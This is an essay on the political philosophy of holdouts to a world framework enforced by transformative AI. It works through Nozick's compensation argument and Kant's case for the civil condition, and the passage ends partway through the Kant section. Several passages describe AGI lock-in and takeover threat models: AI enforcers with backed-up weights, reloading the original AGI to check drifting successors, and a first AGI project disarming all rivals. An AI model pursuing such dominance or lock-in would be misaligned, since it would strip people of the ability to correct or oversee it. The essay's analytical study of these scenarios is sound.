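# Holdouts and Non-Signatories to a Framework Enforced by Transformative AI

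## What it means to refuse a framework that an AI enforces

A framework is a set of basic rules, such as a national constitution, that bind everyone in a territory or in the whole world, whatever else they choose to do. Some researchers expect that a framework could one day be enforced by transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Even if most of the world agreed to such rules, some people, communities and states would refuse to join, and these are called holdouts. (A state that a treaty does not bind is a "non-party" in legal language and a "non-signatory" in everyday speech.) Political philosophers have long asked what those who agreed may do to those who did not. They ask whether paying holdouts, isolating them or including them by force is compatible with the idea that power over people rests on their consent, which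 is a harder question when nobody can escape the enforcer.

A minimal framework might have only two rules. Nobody may build a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human at practically every intellectual task, and nobody may attack a neighbour. AI systems would enforce both rules everywhere, by monitoring the data centres where someone could train a superintelligence and by stopping armies at borders. The framework would leave religion, taxes, schools and forms of government open. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, is one existing attempt to draft something like the first rule. Suppose that a small island republic declines to sign the two-rule framework.

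No framework enforced by transformative AI exists as of December 2026. The current agreements are a voluntary safety pact between President Trump and the heads of AI companies (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026) and an agreement between Washington and Beijing to set up a channel for AI incidents (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026). People are planning for an AI-enforced framework now because leaders at the United Nations have begun to call for restraint in the race to superintelligence (Aguirre, *Statement*, Future of Life Institute, 2026), and because rules in force when such AI arrives may be very hard to change afterwards.

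### How an AI could hold everyone to a rule

The enforcer is either an AI system or the people who direct it, whichever applies the framework by force. The difference matters greatly to a holdout, because people can change their minds, for better or worse, while an AI bound to a fixed text leaves the holdout with nobody to petition.

*Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay from the research group Forethought, describes the fixed-text version, following an earlier paper by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, *AGI and Lock-in*. A dominant power, which could be a country, a company, an alliance or a world government, writes a constitution. It trains an AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a human can) to understand the text and to pursue its enforcement as a goal. It builds its police and military robots to obey the same text and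 to stop anyone from building forces loyal to something else. It stores copies of the AGI's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, in several places, so that the AGI survives if one copy is destroyed. Because AIs that keep learning may drift from their original goals, the power can also reload the original AGI to check its successors.

Two countries could do much the same by treaty, without a single dominant power, if each could verify that the other's military and police AIs were loyal to the treaty. That would take a far better understanding of model weights than anyone has now. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) proposes another option, in which the United States and China jointly build an impartial, AI-controlled military strong enough to deter either of them from breaking a deal. The paper argues that a world police of human soldiers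 was never feasible because any force strong enough to be credible would also be the one most worth capturing. AI systems designed by both sides could in principle be tamper-proof and easy to verify. The paper's outlook on enforcing a deal of this size is "more hopeful than not", though it concedes that a country might secretly gather the means to break away.

### The singleton and lock-in

The end point of such enforcement would be a singleton, which *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, and control the major features of its domain, including taxes and territory. A democratic world republic, a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine could each be a singleton. A world government on Earth would not count if independent space colonies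 lay within reach.

A singleton need not be oppressive or even noticeable. Bostrom imagines a machine that acts only as "a subtle enforcer of certain background conditions", such as security, while those living under it lead enormously varied lives. The two-rule framework seems to fit this description. But its ban on superintelligence also removes the one thing that could overpower the enforcer. An AI that enforces the ban successfully therefore already has the first of Bostrom's two powers, and only its own restraint or design keeps it from acquiring the second. A republic that likes both rules may still refuse the framework for this reason.

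Lock-in means that the rules have become impossible or very hard to change. Forethought finds this idea hard to pin down, because in some of the most worrying cases rulers could change the rules but never will. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman avoid this problem by defining lock-in through uncertainty. A feature of the world locks in at a certain time if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain before then and far fewer outcomes have a real chance afterwards. This definition makes lock-in a matter of degree. It also means that a framework can lock in matters its text never mentions, such as who will own the resources of space.

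A framework can also grow in duration and scope. If a world government secures its power for ten years, uses those years to secure the next twenty, then uses those to secure the next forty, and so on, its temporary power becomes permanent. Forethought calls this "lock-in escape velocity". The rules can expand in the same way, from a few minimal norms that everyone accepts to a much more thorough settlement. This is a way a framework could grow, not a prediction that it will, but it means a holdout may accept everything in a minimal framework and still object to what it could become.

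### What changes for those who refuse

Ordinary enforcement has always left holdouts some room. Sects, deserters and smugglers have lived for centuries in hills and borderlands that no government could afford to police. If sensors and robots become cheap enough, such places disappear. Rival powers disappear too, and Bostrom lists what would be lost with them. When a single state fails today, other states may overtake it or intervene, some of its people may emigrate, foreign technology may filter in, and more flourishing societies offer a model for reform or revolution. None of this would happen in a bad singleton, though a good one might deliberately maintain a variety of societies within itself.

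Human rulers die, and their successors want different things. Forethought describes death as a natural brake on the persistence of any set of values. An AI enforcer does not age, and the people who created it might not either if medicine advances far enough, so a holdout who loses the argument when the framework is set up could not count on the next generation to reopen it.

Cheap and exact monitoring makes evasion harder, but it also allows narrower prohibitions. An inspector who cannot tell a dangerous data centre from a harmless one has to restrict both, while an enforcer that can tell them apart could let the republic keep all its computing except the part that breaks the rule. But someone would have to look inside every data centre on the island, including those of people who have done nothing wrong.

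The last change is that refusal can be far more dangerous. A village that refuses to pay taxes costs its neighbours money, but the neighbours of a country that secretly builds a superintelligence might lose everything if the argument in Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) is right. It argues that after a sufficiently fast jump in capabilities, the first project to build AGI could disarm every other military without bloodshed, prevent anyone from following, and become in effect a world government. Forethought calls this picture speculative, and nobody knows how fast or how concentrated such a jump would be. Even if the argument is right, it supports only the first of the two rules, because a strong enforcer can stop an attack by the island's navy on a neighbour while it is happening.

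The enforcer's strength also weakens the case for acting against the republic before it has done anything. That case rests on the fear that one defector could ruin everyone, but defectors pose less danger to an enforcer nobody can escape than to any government in history. Defenders of acting early must therefore show that it would be too late to act once building had begun. This may be true of superintelligence, but it is false of most other things a holdout might do.

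### Who has not agreed

The republic refuses from the start, which is the simplest kind of refusal. Others join and later want to leave. A government may sign before it understands what it is giving up, and Forethought's paper on early agreements treats this as the main worry about signing anything now. Courts release people from contracts made under duress or by mistake, but seldom for poor judgement alone. The paper suggests that the parties could agree in advance to void their deal if a later AI model, chosen by both, finds that it was badly conceived.

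A time limit is the simpler safeguard. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 provided for a review after thirty years. Intelsat, the US-led project that built the first global network of communications satellites, began under interim agreements, and the philosopher William MacAskill writes in *What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?* that making them temporary helped to bring other countries in. His *Bootstrapping to viatopia* (2025) sketches a global convention with one month to write a constitution for a world with AGI, which could begin with a temporary text that lasts a year. A reader, Jacob Watts, replied that this timetable may itself be a slide into lock-in. Forethought also worries that if one side has grown much stronger by the time a deal expires, the new terms will favour it, and that both sides may race for position beforehand.

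Some people never had the chance to accept or refuse the framework, including small children and the subjects of a dictator who signed on their behalf. Forethought's note on world government points out that even a global democracy would leave most beings who matter morally unrepresented, because most of them are future beings, and animals and digital minds would have no voice either. The note uses this point to play down the gain from widening a coalition of democracies to all countries: going from one ruler to a hundred million represented people is an increase of eight orders of magnitude, while going from there to eight billion adds less than two. The arithmetic is fair as a point about moral diversity, but it doesn't answer the objection of someone among the billions left out.

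Finally, some people will be born or built under rules that others have already settled. If their makers can choose their preferences, as Forethought expects, they may endorse the framework wholeheartedly, but their endorsement will be poor evidence that the framework deserves it.

### Strategic and conscientious refusal

A strategic holdout refuses in order to get better terms or a free ride. Forethought's example of a deal between two great powers shows how much a holdout might gain. Each side controls 10 units of resources today and, without a deal, has an even chance of ending up with 10,000 or 1. If each side values every tenfold increase in resources equally, the gamble is worth the same as a guaranteed 100 units, which is midway between 1 and 10,000 on a logarithmic scale. An even split would give each side 5,000, but either would do better to accept 101 than to have no deal, so a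 stubborn partner could hold out for nearly 9,900. The problem gets worse with more parties, because any one of them can threaten to spoil the agreement.

A conscientious holdout objects to the framework itself. The republic might think it wrong to put any machine in charge of human affairs, in which case no number of units would persuade it to join. The obvious test is whether a holdout would accept the same rules if offered better terms. This is hard to test because strategic holdouts gain by appearing conscientious, and many real refusals have both motives. An enforcer that pays every holdout will soon have more of them, but refusing to pay any means treating conscientious holdouts the same as strategic ones.

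### Express, tacit and hypothetical consent

Express consent is agreement given through an act such as a signature, an oath, or a vote to ratify. It is the strongest kind of consent, but its worth depends on the alternatives open to the person who gives it. Mahmood (2026), in *The AI accord leaves weapons out*, reports that some US policymakers want to extend their country's lead in AI to as much as two years before they negotiate with China, so that Beijing concludes that a deal now is better than a more lopsided one later. If China signed a treaty on those terms, it is unclear how much consent its signature would express.

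Tacit consent is agreement inferred from conduct, usually from staying. John Locke gave the classic account in his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689), which counts even travelling freely on the highway as consent to the government of the place. Locke held that a person who had consented only tacitly could give up his property there and join another commonwealth, or found a new one in some empty part of the world. David Hume answered in *Of the Original Contract* (1748) that a poor peasant who speaks no foreign language has no such choice. He compared inferring the peasant's consent from his staying to saying that a man carried aboard a ship in his sleep consents to the captain's rule because he does not jump into the sea.

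Hume's objection, which concerned people too poor to leave, applies to everyone under a worldwide framework. Residence can express agreement only if leaving would have expressed refusal. With no other state to join and no empty land to settle, staying on Earth is not evidence of agreement. Defenders of such a framework therefore cannot rely on tacit consent unless they create somewhere else to go.

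Hypothetical consent is the agreement a reasonable person would give. It doesn't depend on being able to leave, and it suits the two rules well, since almost anyone has reason to want protection from invasion and from a runaway superintelligence. Its weakness is that nobody has actually given it. Ronald Dworkin objected in the 1970s that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all. Without a contract, there is only an argument that the rules are good for those who live under them. That argument may be enough to justify the rules, but the republic has still refused them.

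### Five ways to respond

An enforcer can leave the island republic alone. This fully respects its refusal, but is safe only while the republic has neither the means nor the wish to build what the signatories fear.

Members can deny holdouts trade, medicines discovered by AI, and protection against attack. This would be much harsher than a club's ordinary exclusion of non-members if the members' AI economy came to produce nearly everything worth having, because exclusion would then work much like a siege. Forethought's note on world government instead recommends giving outsiders major benefits and credible assurances of their sovereignty, but giving authoritarian states among them little formal power. Otherwise, countries outside the first AGI project that feared for their independence might steal the model weights, cut corners on safety in a project of their own, or bomb the leader's facilities.

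The enforcer can forbid certain acts and compensate the republic for the loss. The republic keeps its laws and its independence but may not build a superintelligence. Since it never agreed to the exchange, this is compelled compensation, closer to a compulsory purchase than to a sale. The amount depends heavily on how compensation is measured. Using the numbers above, 100 units would leave a great power no worse off than its gamble, while 5,000 would give it half of what the deal makes possible.

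Quarantine means confining or cutting off a person, group or country because of the danger it poses to others, not as punishment. For the island, it might mean no advanced chips, no network links and inspection of every ship. An enclave is a gentler arrangement, a place set aside where holdouts live by their own rules. The enforcer still maintains the boundary, so the people inside depend on a power they refused to recognise.

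Forced inclusion makes the republic subject to the framework, with its rights and duties, against its will. This is not always the harshest of the five, because an island under a ban it never accepted already has the duties, and inclusion could add a vote on the rules, a court in which to challenge the enforcer and a share in the gains. A conscientious holdout may want none of these, because accepting them would look like agreeing to the framework.

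## Nozick's independents: forbidding people to enforce their own rights, and paying them for it

*Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), by the philosopher Robert Nozick, contains the fullest defence of compelled compensation. Nozick believed that people have rights before any government exists, and that no government may override them for the general good. He nevertheless tried to show that a small state could arise without violating anyone's rights, even if some of the people under it never agreed to it. He was answering individualist anarchists such as the economist Murray Rothbard, who held that every state violates rights because it punishes wrongdoers but forbids others to do the same. If Nozick is right, an enforcer can impose some rules on holdouts without their consent and without wronging them.

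### From feuds to a dominant agency

Nozick begins with what Locke called the state of nature, where no government exists and each person may defend herself, exact compensation and punish those who wrong her. People favour themselves when judging their own cases and overestimate the harm they have suffered, so they punish too much. Feuds follow, and neither side can be sure the other has finished retaliating. Neighbours then form mutual-protection groups, but every member is always on call, and a quarrelsome one can summon the rest whenever he likes. Eventually firms sell protection and investigate complaints before acting on them.

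When clients of two protection firms quarrel, the firms may disagree about who is right and fight. If one firm wins, the loser's customers switch to it. If each wins close to its own headquarters, customers move or change firms until a border forms. If the two are evenly matched, they tire of the expense and agree on a common court. In each case, almost everyone in an area ends up under one system. Nozick thinks protection tends towards monopoly because its value depends on how strong other people's protectors are.

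He calls the result a dominant agency. It falls short of a state because it lets outsiders punish on their own account and protects only those who pay. An agency that forbids private punishment but still protects only its customers is an ultraminimal state. Once it protects everyone in its territory, it is a minimal state, and Nozick thinks no larger state is legitimate. He therefore has to justify two steps, first forbidding private punishment and then protecting everyone.

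### The people who hire nobody

Independents hire no agency and enforce their own rights against everyone, including the agency's clients. Nozick suggests that North America might have had such people if settlers had not forced Native Americans off their land and some Native Americans had declined to join the settlers' society. He starts from Locke's view that nobody may force a person into civil society.

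The agency could try to isolate independents by closing its clients' land to anyone who refused to give up private punishment. But the independents' own land would leave holes in its territory, and an independent with a helicopter or a long-range weapon could still reach a client. The agency could instead let independents act and punish them afterwards if they had made a mistake, but by then the client might be dead. It therefore wants to stop independents in advance, including those whose accusations are true, because it has not yet checked which accusations are true.

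Nozick rules out two easy justifications for forbidding independents to enforce their own rights. The agency cannot claim a special authority, because its powers are only the sum of the rights its clients have transferred to it. Nor can it argue that independents owe it obedience because they benefit from the peace it keeps. Nozick imagines a neighbourhood whose residents take turns spending a day running a public address system, playing records and telling stories. Someone who has enjoyed listening from his window has no duty to give up a day when his turn comes. On Nozick's view, the island republic likewise owes the signatories to a framework nothing for benefits it never asked for, so they cannot demand that it obey their rules on the ground that it free-rides on their peace.

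### When to forbid an act and when to charge for it

Before deciding what the agency may do, Nozick asks why anyone should forbid harmful acts at all. A legal system could allow them and require the person responsible to compensate the victim fully, which means leaving the victim no worse off than if the act had never happened.

His first answer is fear. A man who hears that his neighbour broke an arm in a fall and collected $2,000 may think the neighbour lucky. But if he hears that somebody may break his own arm next month and pay him $2,000, he will spend the month afraid. Everyone who lives under such a system feels this fear, including people who are never attacked and so never compensated. Some takings don't cause it, since few people would worry that somebody might borrow their car and repay them in full.

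Nozick also objects to how payment after the fact divides the gains. Suppose a man would pay up to $100 to cross his neighbour's land and the neighbour would accept $40. If the man may cross first and compensate later, he pays $40 and keeps the whole $60 gain. Nozick sees no reason why one side should always get all of it. The fair price is the one the two would have agreed on, which he calls market compensation, and the best way to find it is to make the man ask first.

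Getting the victim's consent beforehand is sometimes impossible or prohibitively expensive, for instance when nobody knows who the victim will be. In such cases Nozick allows some acts that cause no general fear, provided that the actor compensates the victim, though he admits he has no exact rule for choosing which acts to allow. He is less sure still about acts that only risk harm. A theory on which stealing a pin violates someone's rights has no natural way to set how likely harm must be before a risky act violates them too.

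These arguments seem to imply that the agency should have to buy the independents' agreement, since it knows exactly who they are. Nozick replies that such a purchase would not be a productive exchange. A buyer normally ends up better off than if the seller had nothing to do with him, but someone who pays a protection racketeer to leave him alone is no better off than if the racketeer did not exist. Because there is no gain to divide, the seller may claim compensation for what he loses by abstaining, but not whatever price the buyer could pay.

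At this point the holdout loses the right to an asking price. Rothbard (1977), in *Robert Nozick and the Immaculate Conception of the State*, calls this the "drop dead" principle and objects that each of two bidders at an auction would also be better off if the other dropped dead. That example fails because outbidding someone doesn't violate their rights, and Nozick would forbid only acts that violate rights or might do so. A version that Rothbard credits to David Gordon is harder to answer. Customers of a small rival agency would be better off if the dominant agency did not exist, so by the same reasoning they may forbid the dominant agency's activities.

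The principle does separate two kinds of strategic holdout. A state that threatens to build a dangerous machine only so that others will pay it to stop is in the same position as the racketeer. A great power that brings its own resources to a deal is not, because its partners gain something they would lack if it did not exist. Nozick's argument gives them no reason to refuse it a share.

### The right not to be judged by an unreliable method

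The agency's case rests on the idea that a person may refuse punishment by a bad procedure. Nozick sees that this cannot quite be a right to the procedure least likely to find an innocent person guilty, because any court could protect the innocent better by adding a lottery that frees nine in ten of those it convicts, including the guilty. People weigh the risk of wrongful punishment against the risk of crime differently, so even sincere people with the same information will prefer different procedures. Nozick concludes that they must tolerate procedures in the "neighborhood" of their own and may forbid those that are far riskier.

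Nozick has a second argument for the same conclusion, which Eric Mack sets out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy*. It is wrong to punish someone without good grounds for believing them guilty, even if they are guilty. A client may therefore resist an independent who has only a hunch, and the agency may resist on the client's behalf.

The whole argument then has these premises:

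1. Without a government, people may defend their rights and punish those who violate them.
2. An agency has only the rights that its clients transfer to it.
3. Nobody may punish a person without good grounds, reached by a reliable method, for believing them guilty.
4. Anyone may stop a punishment that lacks such grounds, or hire an agency to stop it.
5. One agency is strong enough to do this for its clients against everybody else.
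6. People who forbid risky acts for their own security must compensate those whom the ban disadvantages.

The first five premises give the agency an effective monopoly, which makes it an ultraminimal state. It claims no special right, since independents may also resist unreliable punishment, but only the agency is strong enough to enforce its own judgment of reliability every time. Under the sixth premise, it must become a minimal state.

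### What the agency owes

Nozick arrives at his principle of compensation through the case of an epileptic whom others forbid to drive. The man might have driven all his life without hurting anyone. In a society where nearly everybody depends on a car, he now has to pay for taxis so that others can be safer, and Nozick thinks those others should compensate him. But Nozick thinks they owe nothing to someone they stop from playing Russian roulette on them, or to a manufacturer who must give up a dangerous process but has other profitable ones.

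Unlike the manufacturer, the epileptic is disadvantaged compared with the normal situation, which is a narrower condition than being worse off than before. The manufacturer loses money but can still earn a living as others do, so he has no claim to compensation. If the process were his only possible livelihood, he might have one.

Nozick argues that the agency may have a right to forbid the act on condition that it pays compensation. This is his reply to the objection that the agency need not pay if it has a right to forbid the act, and must stop forbidding it if it has no such right. He concedes that the principle is still "somewhat fuzzy" and that he is not completely comfortable relying on it.

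Forbidding an independent to punish the agency's clients leaves her defenceless against them, which is a serious disadvantage. The cheapest remedy is usually for the agency to protect her in disputes with those clients. It may deduct what she would have spent on protecting herself, and it owes nothing to an independent who can comfortably afford a policy. The agency's clients pay higher fees to fund this protection, but Nozick denies that this is redistribution, because they owe the compensation for imposing the ban.

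### An example with numbers

Suppose an independent called Nora makes ten accusations a year against clients of the agency, and half of the people she accuses are innocent. She judges guilt by questioning the neighbours, a method that finds one in ten innocent people guilty. The agency's courts make that mistake with one in a hundred. On average, Nora would wrongly punish 0.5 clients a year and the agency would wrongly punish 0.05, so a ban prevents 0.45 wrongful punishments a year. If each costs its victim $2,000, the ban is worth $900 a year to the clients.

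Nora spends $300 a year enforcing her rights against clients, and a basic policy covering the same disputes costs $500. The agency therefore owes her $200 a year, which it can pay by selling her the policy for $300. But Nora also likes to judge her own disputes and would give that up only for another $500, so the least she would accept voluntarily is $700. In a free negotiation she would get between $700 and $900. She receives $200 because Nozick counts the cost of cover as a disadvantage, but not the value she places on independence.

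If Nora's method were wrong in only two cases out of a hundred, the ban would prevent 0.05 wrongful punishments a year and be worth $100. The agency would have to tolerate her procedure because it would be close enough to its own, and the clients would not want to pay $200 for the ban anyway. The duty to pay restrains the agency in this case, but it gives much less protection to a committed anarchist who would not give up judging her own disputes for less than $5,000 a year. The clients gain only $900 from the ban, so no voluntary bargain with her is possible, but the agency may still impose the ban and pay her $200.

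Nozick did not write about AI, but the same calculation applies to the two-rule framework. If the ban on superintelligence applies to everyone and the island republic has other ways to prosper, it is in the manufacturer's position and the signatories owe it nothing for that ban. If they also forbid it to use its navy against members who wrong it, they owe it protection against those members and a court that will hear its complaints. They would owe it more if they had to leave it no worse off or give it an equal share of the gains.

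### Objections to the dominant agency

Rothbard rejects the first step of Nozick's argument, that one protection agency or network of agencies would become dominant. The United States had more than 23,000 professional arbitrators when he wrote, and none was becoming dominant. Merchants, nobles and the Church ran competing courts at the medieval fairs of Champagne. Firms that agree to respect one another's judges, he argues, do not thereby become "one unified federal judicial system", as Nozick supposes. Roy Childs, another anarchist critic, compared treating such firms as one system to calling all food growers a single monopoly. Mack also thinks that the network might contain too much competition to count as a state. The objection is strong against Nozick's account but has little bearing on a framework enforced by AI, because dominance there comes from the strength of the AI. The open question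 is what the dominant party may do with that strength.

Rothbard adds that no actual state arose in the way Nozick describes, so at best the argument could justify some future state. Nozick had already argued that a story of how a state could have arisen is illuminating even if no state arose that way. But he also seems committed to judging a state by its origins, which Mack finds odd. If a gang built its power by murder and plunder, but then sincerely reformed and now only protects people's rights, surely its present conduct matters more than its past.

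Highly critical books on Nozick, such as Jonathan Wolff's (1991), are easier to find than recent defences of this part of his argument, but Ralf Bader offered one in 2017. When property has been stolen, justice requires restoring the holdings that would have existed without the theft. Bader argues that political institutions with an unjust past must likewise become what would have arisen justly, which on Nozick's account is a minimal state. An AI enforcer that seized its position would then have to give up any powers beyond those that voluntary agencies would have acquired. Bader's argument makes Nozick's account of how a state could arise justly relevant to real institutions, but it helps only if the steps in that account are sound.

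A writer in Mises Wire points out that if everyone joined Nozick's agency, it would be a firm whose customers had all signed contracts, not a state. Nozick needs a substantial number of people to stay outside so that the agency can forbid them to enforce their own rights. Similarly, a framework that everyone signed would be a large voluntary association, and it would become a government only by imposing its rules on holdouts.

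### Objections to coercion on grounds of risk

Rothbard would allow force only against someone who is openly committing aggression. Once fear of what people might do justifies force, he sees no stopping point. A government could lock up an entire demographic group with a high crime rate and compensate its members with good food and playgrounds, or ban alcohol and hand out free grape juice. *Emergent Problems and Optimal Solutions*, Joshua Rabinowitz's 1978 doctoral thesis at MIT, approaches the same problem differently, arguing that Nozick's treatment of risky but non-aggressive acts is "radically mistaken" and exposes the limits of starting from a state of nature.

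Nozick relies on the cost of compensation to prevent the slide. People won't pay for a ban if compensating those it disadvantages would cost more than the ban is worth to them. That works tolerably well in Nora's neighbourhood. It would work badly for an enforcer with an enormously productive AI economy, which could afford to compensate people for almost anything it chose to forbid. On the other hand, Rothbard's rule would require the neighbours of a state building a superintelligence to wait for an attack that they might not survive. Some coercion on grounds of risk seems unavoidable, so a framework needs limits on which risks justify it, and requiring compensation does not set those limits by itself.

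The agency also creates risks. Childs asked what would check a monopoly that judges the legitimacy of its own procedures. Nozick answers that independents have the same right to resist unreliable punishment but lack the strength to use it. This explains why the agency will win, but it gives an independent no reason to accept the result. A conscientious holdout who regards the AI enforcer as the most dangerous thing in the world is in the same position. Nozick recognized the difficulty and describes two groups, each convinced that the other's procedures are dangerous, whose disagreement "may extend all the way up the ladder of procedures". He offers no way to settle it.

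Jeffrey Paul had turned this into a logical objection in *Nozick, Anarchism and Procedural Rights* (1977). As Rothbard summarises it, a right to a fair procedure implies a right to a procedure for choosing procedures, then to a procedure for choosing that one, and so on. The premise about good grounds partly avoids this regress, because a person can have good grounds for a belief without a prior ruling on what counts as good grounds. But Mack objects that punishing a guilty man on a hunch may be morally wrong without violating any of his rights. In that case the agency isn't entitled to use force to prevent it, and claiming that it does violate a right assumes what Nozick was trying to prove.

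Robert Holmes raised a neater puzzle, also in 1977. Every stage of Nozick's story, including the ultraminimal state, is supposed to be innocent, yet Nozick says it would be wrong for that state to stay as it is. There is a good answer to this puzzle. The agency may impose the ban only if it compensates the independents, so the ultraminimal state is like a customer who has taken the goods and not yet paid, and it has done nothing wrong so long as it goes on to compensate them.

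### Whether a payment can replace consent

Randy Barnett objects to the core of the theory: "all violations of rights should be prohibited. That's what right means." He and Rothbard argue that a wrongdoer owes compensation after a violation, but that being willing to pay it does not give permission in advance, just as someone willing to pay for the furniture in a house may not enter and smash it.

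Mack explains the dispute with a legal distinction between property rules, which forbid taking something without the owner's consent, and liability rules, which allow it if the taker compensates the owner. Nozick needs independents' rights to be protected only by a liability rule, or the agency could not override them in exchange for compensation. Yet later in the same book, when attacking redistributive taxation, he treats people's rights over their labour and property as protected by a property rule. Mack notes that a liability rule would let the state tax people without their consent if it gave them protection worth as much in return. Nozick told him around 1980 that he had not anticipated this argument. It is hard to see why the right to judge one's own disputes should get weaker protection than the right to one's wages, except that Nozick's argument for the state requires it.

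In *Nozick's Reply to the Anarchist* (2009), Helga Varden also argues that compensation cannot remedy the infringement of the procedural rights of those who never consented. Mack makes a related point in his *Notes to Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* (2026). If clients have a firm right against unreliable punishment, their agency may stop Nora without paying her. If Nora has a firm right to use her method, the agency needs her agreement and cannot pay her $200 instead. Nozick's duty to pay therefore applies only if Nora's claim is strong enough to require compensation but too weak to let her refuse.

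Childs complained that the compensation on offer is the state itself, and that "we can't reject it." This is not quite fair, since Nozick does not make anyone buy the agency's services. Nora can leave the policy unsigned and fend for herself, but she cannot refuse the ban, even by turning down the money. Childs also predicted a spiral in which compensation raises the agency's fees, more clients leave, and the agency has to compensate them too, until it collapses. Nozick's narrow measure of compensation helps him here, because clients who could comfortably pay for their own cover would get nothing for leaving. It also limits the incentive to refuse merely in order to be paid.

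Rothbard imagines an anarchist so distressed by the founding of the state that no sum could console him, and concludes that a single such person defeats Nozick's theory. Nozick can reply that his theory requires compensation for disadvantages, not for distress. The reply is consistent, but it shows that compensation is not equivalent to consent. Consent gives a person control over whether something happens, including the right to refuse for reasons that others think foolish. Nozick's payment gives the anarchist no such control and protects only part of his welfare, at a value somebody else has worked out. That may be enough for a strategic holdout, which wanted money. It doesn't answer a conscientious holdout's objection, though it is still better than a ban with no payment.

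### If the judge is more reliable than any human

If an AI enforcer decided disputes more accurately than any person or court, Nozick's premises might seem to rule out all private judgement, because everyone else's methods would be unreliable by comparison. Nozick never considered this case, so what follows is an inference from his premises.

The answer depends partly on how one measures the distance between procedures. Say that a good human court wrongly convicts one innocent defendant in a hundred and the AI one in ten thousand. The court adds just under one percentage point to an innocent defendant's risk of conviction, about the same gap that the agency had to tolerate when Nora's error rate was two in a hundred. But the court's error rate is a hundred times the AI's, a far higher ratio than Nora's at her most careless. Nozick never says which measure he means. If he means the ratio,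 more human courts would be outlawed each time the AI improved, even though the courts had not changed. The added risk is the better measure because it is what a defendant has reason to fear.

The argument also lets the agency protect only its own clients from punishment by others, so it doesn't justify closing the republic's courts to disputes among islanders who accept them. AI might even make private enforcement easier to defend. An independent who asks the AI for a verdict and acts only when it confirms her accusation has grounds as good as the enforcer's own. Childs described a rival agency that copies the state's procedures and lets the state watch its trials, so that nobody can call it riskier than the state. If the republic likewise ran an exact copy of the enforcer's model on the same evidence, its judgements would be as reliable as the enforcer's, and the enforcer would need some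 other reason to forbid them, such as a fear of what else the copy might do.

Accuracy about facts also leaves some disputes unresolved. A better judge can reduce both wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals, but as long as some errors remain, people will disagree about which kind is worse. Accuracy can't settle what rights people have either, so a holdout may agree with the AI about every fact in a case and still reject the framework.

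Finally, Nozick's premise concerns what people have good grounds to believe, so it is not enough for the AI to be reliable. The agency could stop Nora because it had not found her method reliable, and she may resist the enforcer's punishments for the same reason if she cannot check its error rate. Mack observes that Nozick never decided what an agency would owe rivals whose methods were sound but unproven. An AI whose makers could not demonstrate its reliability to outsiders would be in the same position as those rivals, but it would also be the strongest party.

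## Kant's neighbour: whether a person may be compelled to live under common law

Nozick's agency could stop Nora from punishing its clients only because her method was unreliable. Immanuel Kant thought that even a perfectly fair and accurate person has no authority to judge a neighbour and enforce the judgement, and that the neighbour has no such authority over her. He thought both must live under a common legislature, court and police, which he calls the civil condition, and that either may force the other to enter it. Neither owes the other compensation for giving up private enforcement, because neither had a full right to it.

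Kant argues that people may require a neighbour who lives outside any law either to join them in a legal community or to move away. He puts this most bluntly in a footnote to *On Perpetual Peace* (1795, translated by Ian Johnston in 2012). Where neighbours live under the same law, he says, neither may treat the other as an enemy until the other has done some harm. But a person or a people outside any law harms others just by living close to them, because nothing in that lawless condition guarantees their safety. This argument supports forced inclusion even for holdouts who have never actively hurt anyone. Kant gives the full argument in *Science of Right* (1797), which most scholars now call the *Doctrine of Right*.

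### One meadow and two households

Suppose Anna and Ben live in a valley with no government. Anna clears and fences a meadow. While she stands on it, Ben cannot push her off without wronging her, because everyone has an innate right over their own body. But Anna claims that the meadow is hers even when she is at the other end of the valley.

Arthur Ripstein's *Three Defects in the State of Nature*, a chapter of his book *Force and Freedom* (2009), finds three problems with such a claim. One is that Anna put Ben under a new duty by fencing the meadow, and he took no part in the decision. Locke would answer that she left enough good land for others. Ripstein replies that this shows only that the duty is no great burden and does not explain how one person could impose it on another.

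A. John Simmons, a contemporary follower of Locke, thinks people impose duties on one another like this all the time. Someone who starts a game on a public tennis court obliges others to keep off, an inventor who registers a patent restricts every competitor, and a collector may buy the rare stamp that others were saving up for. Ripstein answers that the tennis court and the patent depend on existing public institutions. The stamp buyer creates no new duty, since the other collectors already had to leave the stamp alone when it belonged to the seller. Anna's fence does create a new duty, and it can bind Ben only under a general rule, made in everyone's name including his, that lets people acquire land.

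That deals with Simmons's examples, but a Lockean can say that morality already contains such a rule, so no legislature has to pass it. Kant partly agrees. He thinks people must be able to own things, since otherwise useful land would lie idle for no reason, and under section 9 of the *Science of Right*, Anna has a provisional right to the meadow before any state exists. But he denies that she can make this right conclusive by herself.

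Even if Ben accepts the rule about fencing land, a second problem remains because neither household has any assurance about the other. According to section 8, Ben need not keep off Anna's meadow unless he has a guarantee that she will keep off his woodland. Kant's concern is Ben's standing, since if he holds back without a guarantee, what he owns depends on Anna's goodwill. Thomas Hobbes had a different worry, that whoever keeps an agreement first will be cheated. Anna's promise doesn't help because nobody can enforce it, so only a power over both of them can give each the guarantee.

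The last problem would arise even between honest people with a police force. If the river moves twenty metres, Anna and Ben may disagree in good faith about where the boundary now runs. A rule that Anna's land ends at the river leaves open which bank counts, and a further rule about how to apply it would itself have to be applied. If Anna's opinion settled the matter, Ben's rights would extend only as far as she thought they did. They need a court whose ruling binds them both. Ripstein stresses that the ruling is final because the court has public authority, not because it never errs.

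Kant disagrees here with Nozick, whose premises would let Anna act on the verdicts of a reliable enough AI. Kant would say that Ben had never authorised Anna's AI to decide for him, and that making it more accurate would not give it that authority.

### What Anna may force Ben to do

Each problem requires its own institution. A legislature makes the rule in everyone's name, an executive guarantees it and a court applies it. Ripstein argues that none of the three works without the others. A court and a police force with no legislature, for instance, would only impose their officials' will.

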